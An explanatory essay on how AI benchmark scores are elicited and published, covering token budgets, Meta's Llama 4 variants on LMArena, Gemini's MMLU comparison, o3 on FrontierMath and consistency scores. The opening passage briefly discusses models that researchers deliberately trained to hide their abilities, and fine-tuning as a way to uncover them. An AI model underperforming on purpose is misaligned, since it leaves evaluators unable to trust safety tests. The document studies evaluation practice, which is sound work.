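These results support fine-tuning as a routine part of safety tests. However, researchers had deliberately made these models hide their abilities, and a model that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently. Fine-tuning also works best with correct examples, which people may be unable to write if the hidden ability exceeds their own. Outside testers often can't fine-tune a commercial model.

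### Whether anyone would run such a system

One can object that elicitation without limits measures a system that no user would run. Few customers would let a model submit 999 answers or use 50 million tokens on one question. OpenAI partly accepts this objection. Its standard is a reasonable budget for a capable user, and it warns that too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

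As an argument about cost, the objection is weaker than it sounds. At $100 an hour, a skilled person would cost $1,400 for a 14-hour task, while AISI's most expensive attempts in March cost less than $60. Newer models could cost several times as much and still be cheaper than the person.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending per task is rising. Models now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and they may also use more computing relative to what a person would cost. Suppose a model spends $5 on a task that takes a person one hour and $70 on one that takes 14 hours. Both cost $5 per hour of human work, so the longer task explains the larger bill. The objection to high spending would have some force if the model spent $70 on the one-hour task.

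The objection has more force against the extra help that some tests provide. A model that learns at once whether each answer is right, or gets credit for the best of its many answers, has an advantage that most users can't get by spending more. Roughly half of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam disappeared without that feedback. Hacking is an exception, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked. For that kind of misuse, a test with a large budget and immediate feedback is closer to real conditions than a test without them.

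A single token budget can't suit both a customer and a safety evaluator. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score at every budget up to a high limit, so that a customer can find the score for the budget they would use and an evaluator can see whether the score has stopped rising. Of the 61 model reports, leaderboards and benchmark papers the researchers checked, 42 didn't even give a token limit.

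## Which results get published

A developer that published its model's score at every token budget would still choose which version of the model to test, which rival scores to show beside its own and which of many runs to announce. Any of these choices can change a headline figure, even if every reported number is accurate. The best-documented case is Meta's Llama 4.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

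Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 5, 2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. The announcement advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, and credited it to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released.

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Nobody checks the answers against a key, so an answer can win because it is correct, but also because it is friendlier or better laid out.

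The site turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. If R is a model's rating, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. The site uses a method called the Bradley-Terry model to find the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely. A win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, and the method can compare two models that have never been matched against each other.

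The experimental Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The version people could download did significantly worse when it entered the ranking, The Decoder reports. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 battles to show what users had voted for.

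Presentation probably explains some of the difference. LMArena has a style control setting, which tries to separate the content of an answer from its style. With it switched on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Maverick was a respectable model, but its general ability didn't justify second place.

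In Meta's partial defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, despite its title, that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could get near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant this as a criticism of the leaderboard, and it is a fair one, but it also means that people could learn very little from the score of 1417 about the model they were downloading.

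The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score in such a table may be accurate, but no single model produced them all.

### Twenty-seven private variants

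Three weeks after the launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had been testing on a much larger scale. They collected sample battles from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies had entered the anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March alone, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 in the whole period and Amazon 7, The Decoder reports. Singh and colleagues found none from academic labs.

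A company that tests variants privately sees each one's score and doesn't have to publish any of them, so it can release the best variant and withdraw the rest. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to LMArena that its own models appeared in too few battles. They disclose this conflict of interest.

The study also found that companies get unequal amounts of data from the site. Google's models had received about 19.2% of all the test prompts and OpenAI's about 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. The prompts are valuable for training. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, when none of its training data came from the Arena, and 49.9% when 70% did. They saw little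 benefit on other tasks, which suggests that the training mainly taught the model what Arena users like, rather than improving it in general.

### How far luck lifts the best of 27

If the 27 variants had all been equally good, their measured ratings would still have differed, because each depends on a limited number of votes, and the highest would probably have belonged to a variant that had been lucky. As with the best of several equally good scaffolds, the highest rating is expected to exceed the true one by cₖ · σ, where σ is now the standard error of one rating and k the number of variants. For 10 variants c is about 1.54, for 27 it is 2.0 and for 50 it is 2.25. The best of 27 is therefore rated on average two standard errors too high, which puts its true rating near the lower edge of the 95% interval that the leaderboard prints beside it. That interval is valid only for a variant chosen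 without looking at the scores.

To express this in Arena points we need σ. Against evenly matched opponents with well-established ratings, n votes give a standard error of roughly 347/√n points. (The observed win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and near an even match each point is worth 0.00144 of win rate.)

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Bias, best of 10 | Bias, best of 27 | Bias, best of 50 |
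|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Most of the score inflation comes from the first few variants. Going from one variant to ten adds 10 points at 3,000 votes, and going from ten to 50 adds only another 4 or 5.

Luck of this size can reorder models with close scores. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

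Luck probably explains little of the Llama 4 case, though. Meta had tuned the ranked version, but not the released one, to please voters, so the two would probably have scored differently even with unlimited votes.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this, most convincingly the size of the bias. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates in a summary box, based on a simulation, that testing ten variants adds about 100 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers chose, and that this width determined the result. When LMArena simulated identical entries with real Arena data, 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points.

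LMArena is right about the 100 points. The paper is also inconsistent, because its main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, and adding variants to the same simulation can't make the gain smaller. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the 100-point claim requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the 50-point claim requires about 27. The box may be left over from an earlier draft, since the main text describes simulated battles and Bradley-Terry ratings, which LMArena said were missing. LMArena's figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the table above.

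The note also distinguishes a variant that scores higher through luck from one that is actually better. LMArena sees helping a company find its better variant as part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable if the company then releases the variant it picked, which Meta didn't. "Better" here also means better at winning Arena votes, so a company that tries 27 versions and keeps the one voters prefer may be selecting for charm as much as for ability. Collecting more votes won't correct that.

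Extra votes do correct the luck. If the site pools n votes from before the release with m fresh ones, the bias shrinks to

cₖ · σ · n / (n + m)

With 27 variants, 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, the bias falls from 13 points to about 8. LMArena is right that the bias eventually disappears. But companies announce scores at launch, when the bias is largest, and few newspapers check the ranking again two months later.

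LMArena notes that the identical copies' scores have overlapping confidence intervals, and a 17-point gap is ordinary noise when each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. But Singh and colleagues are also right that a company allowed to choose which score to publish can turn that noise into a higher rank.

Another dispute is mostly about definitions. LMArena says that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, and that the paper's figure of about 9% leaves out Llama and other models whose weights are public but whose training data isn't. The paper counts those separately, at 29.7%. Its two figures add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

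Whether the testing was secret also depends on what "secret" means. LMArena published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and says any company could enter as many variants as the system had room for. But in its reply it also promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, so presumably the old one didn't. LMArena also says it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere's use of private testing began with their own experiment.

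### What the leaderboard changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | A score is "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes after release, if the company tested more than 10 variants at once |
| June 2025 | A public list of retired models |
| July 2025 | New weights for models with few votes, and wider confidence intervals |
| September 2025 | A "preliminary" label for any model first tested anonymously, however many variants there were |
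| By April 2026 | For early access before release, written confirmation that the tested model is the one the company will release |

Under the first rule, in the policy that LMArena (2025) published in May, a company with exactly ten variants escaped the label but still got about three-quarters of the bias that 27 variants would give. The September rule, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, closed that loophole.

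The last change addresses what Meta did. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site removes a model if the released version differs from the one tested before release. A company can still tune a model for the Arena, but it has to release that same model to its users.

Singh and colleagues asked first for Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of about three variants at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. A reader who sees a new model at the top can't tell whether it was the company's first entry or its thirtieth. Arena has also become less specific about the data it shares. In 2025 it promised to share all the votes behind the public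 leaderboard, but its current policy refers only to sharing "portions".

### Gemini's 90% and GPT-4's 86.4%

A company can also mislead by choosing what to compare its model with. When Google announced Gemini in December 2023, its largest version, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. Google's table compared this with 86.4% for GPT-4, but the two models had answered in different ways. GPT-4's figure came from OpenAI's own report and used five solved examples and one answer per question. Gemini Ultra answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the model's answer without random variation was used.

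Google's technical report on Gemini also gives the results for both models with the same methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Chain-of-thought, one answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Chain-of-thought, most common of 32 answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| The same, with the fallback to one answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 led in the first three rows, though only barely in the second, and Gemini led in the last. Google's launch table compared Gemini's score in the last row with GPT-4's in the first. Using the last row for both would have reduced Gemini's lead only from 3.6 points to 2.7. The choice of method mattered far more, because the fallback rule added 5 points to Gemini's score and nothing to GPT-4's.

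The 90.0% is still a legitimate result. The final answer was determined by the model's own answers, whereas pass@k relies on an outside check to identify a correct one. A customer willing to pay for 32 answers could therefore have done the same. Google also printed both settings in the table, while OpenAI never named the chart behind GPT-4's bar exam percentile.

The weaker claim was that Gemini was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The benchmark's makers had estimated expert performance at 89.8%, 0.2 points below Gemini's score. With some 14,000 questions, the margin of error on Gemini's score alone is about half a point, and the expert figure was only a rough estimate. When Gemini was given five examples in the prompt and allowed one answer per question, it scored 6 points below the expert estimate.

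### The o3 that OpenAI tested and the o3 it sold

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. No earlier model had scored above 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI then measured its score at about 10%.

The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is too large to be explained by chance. Epoch AI thought it likely that OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed when it ran its test. If so, OpenAI's score has a margin of error of about 6 points. Epoch AI's score, on a later set of 290 problems, has a margin of between 3 and 4 points. The gap is about twice the combined margin of error.

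Epoch AI suggested three reasons for the gap: a stronger scaffold at OpenAI, more computing per problem and a different set of problems. The difference in computing was at least partly visible in December, when OpenAI's chart showed both the 25.2% and a lower score, at about the level Epoch AI later found. The press repeated the higher number.

The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on another benchmark, reported that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that all its computing settings were smaller than the December version's. An OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI hadn't misreported the December result, but the model that solved a quarter of FrontierMath's problems wasn't the one customers could buy.

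The case attracted more suspicion because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only on the day of the o3 announcement, and later said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though not to a held-out set, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open.

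There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released model's lower score doesn't settle the question, because the higher score came from a different model. But OpenAI could study the kind of problem in the test while its rivals couldn't, and practice on similar questions can raise a score even if the model never sees the real ones. For several weeks, readers of FrontierMath scores could not have known that OpenAI, one of the companies being compared, had commissioned the test.

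### One right answer and sixteen

A developer may run a model several times and report the best try, the average or how often every try succeeds. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters on questions that seem easy. In one, the model is given a picture of several coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

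The benchmark from Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family consists of an original and three close variants with, for example, different names or a different layout. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. From these runs they estimated the chance that a model gets a single try right, the chance that it gets at least one of 16 tries right (four at each question in a family) and the chance that it gets all 16 right. If c of a model's n runs on a question are correct, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, are all correct is

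pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Multiplying this over the four questions, with k = 4, gives the strictest score.

| Model | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

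The best and worst models in the study are about equal in the middle column but 74 points apart in the last. The top five models average 85.8% on the strict score, although each gets 96% to 98% of individual attempts right.

A score is bound to fall somewhat when a model must get a question right on all 16 tries. If the tries were independent, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. Astra does much better than that because it tends to fail the same few questions on every run. For the same reason, four tries at a question are hardly better than one (97.9% against 97.8%), and a user who gets a wrong answer from Astra gains little by asking again. Asking again helps with Flash-Lite, where four tries raise the chance of at least one right answer from 69% to 84%, if the user can recognise the right answer.

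The strict score also depends on settings. The table uses the highest effort setting tested for each model, and the paper names that setting beside every score. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon falls from 80.5% to 63.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra, listed at 92.4%, loses 18 to 20 points, so someone using it at low effort should expect something closer to 73%. Refusals also lower the score. Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and without those refusals it would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

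These percentages aren't failure rates for simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. They chose the variants in a similar way. A benchmark made of questions that models have failed will make models look unreliable, just as a table of a company's best results will make its model look strong. Kelly and colleagues explain this selection, and most of the 18 models came out after it was finished, so the questions weren't picked to defeat those models in particular.

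The questions are also a little harder for people than the paper's framing suggests. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three solved. On the remaining questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models on one try. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 originals, or 63%. No one person answered all four variants four times each, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%. The models' mistakes are still strange, since about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and reading pictures was what people did best. But the study doesn't show that an ordinary person would be more consistent than Astra.

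### The case for showing a model at its best

Developers can fairly reply that every score requires some choice of settings, and that a poor choice would also mislead. A model that can reach 90% with 32 tries does have that ability, and a company would be foolish to hide it. Most of the cases above also came with labels that an attentive reader could have noticed on the first day: Meta wrote "experimental", Google named both methods, OpenAI drew two bars, and Anthropic noted that Opus 4.5 had made several attempts at the company's engineering exam.

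People who repeat a score rarely include its label. A headline has room for "1417 on LMArena" but not for an explanation that readers can't download the version tested. Labels also tend to name the setting without giving its effect on the score. "Experimental chat version" was accurate, but readers couldn't have guessed from it that the released model would score so much lower. Google's report is a better example because it gave the scores under the other methods, even those where Gemini lost.

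Arena partly remedies this by putting the setting in the model's name, so anyone who copies the name also copies the setting. Recent entries include "Claude Opus 5.5 (Max)", which gives the effort level, and "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)", which gives both effort and scaffold. Reporting is less consistent elsewhere, and many reports give no token limit.

Leaving out results can make a model look better than it is, even if every published figure and footnote is correct. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and chance moves the difference on each by about 2 points either way. If the company publishes only the eight results most favorable to its own model, it will show an average lead of about 1.9 points, probably without a single loss.

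A company can have honest reasons for leaving out a benchmark. OpenAI, for example, dropped SWE-bench Verified and published the audit behind its decision. But when a company leaves a benchmark out of its next announcement without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it lost faith in the test or didn't like its score.
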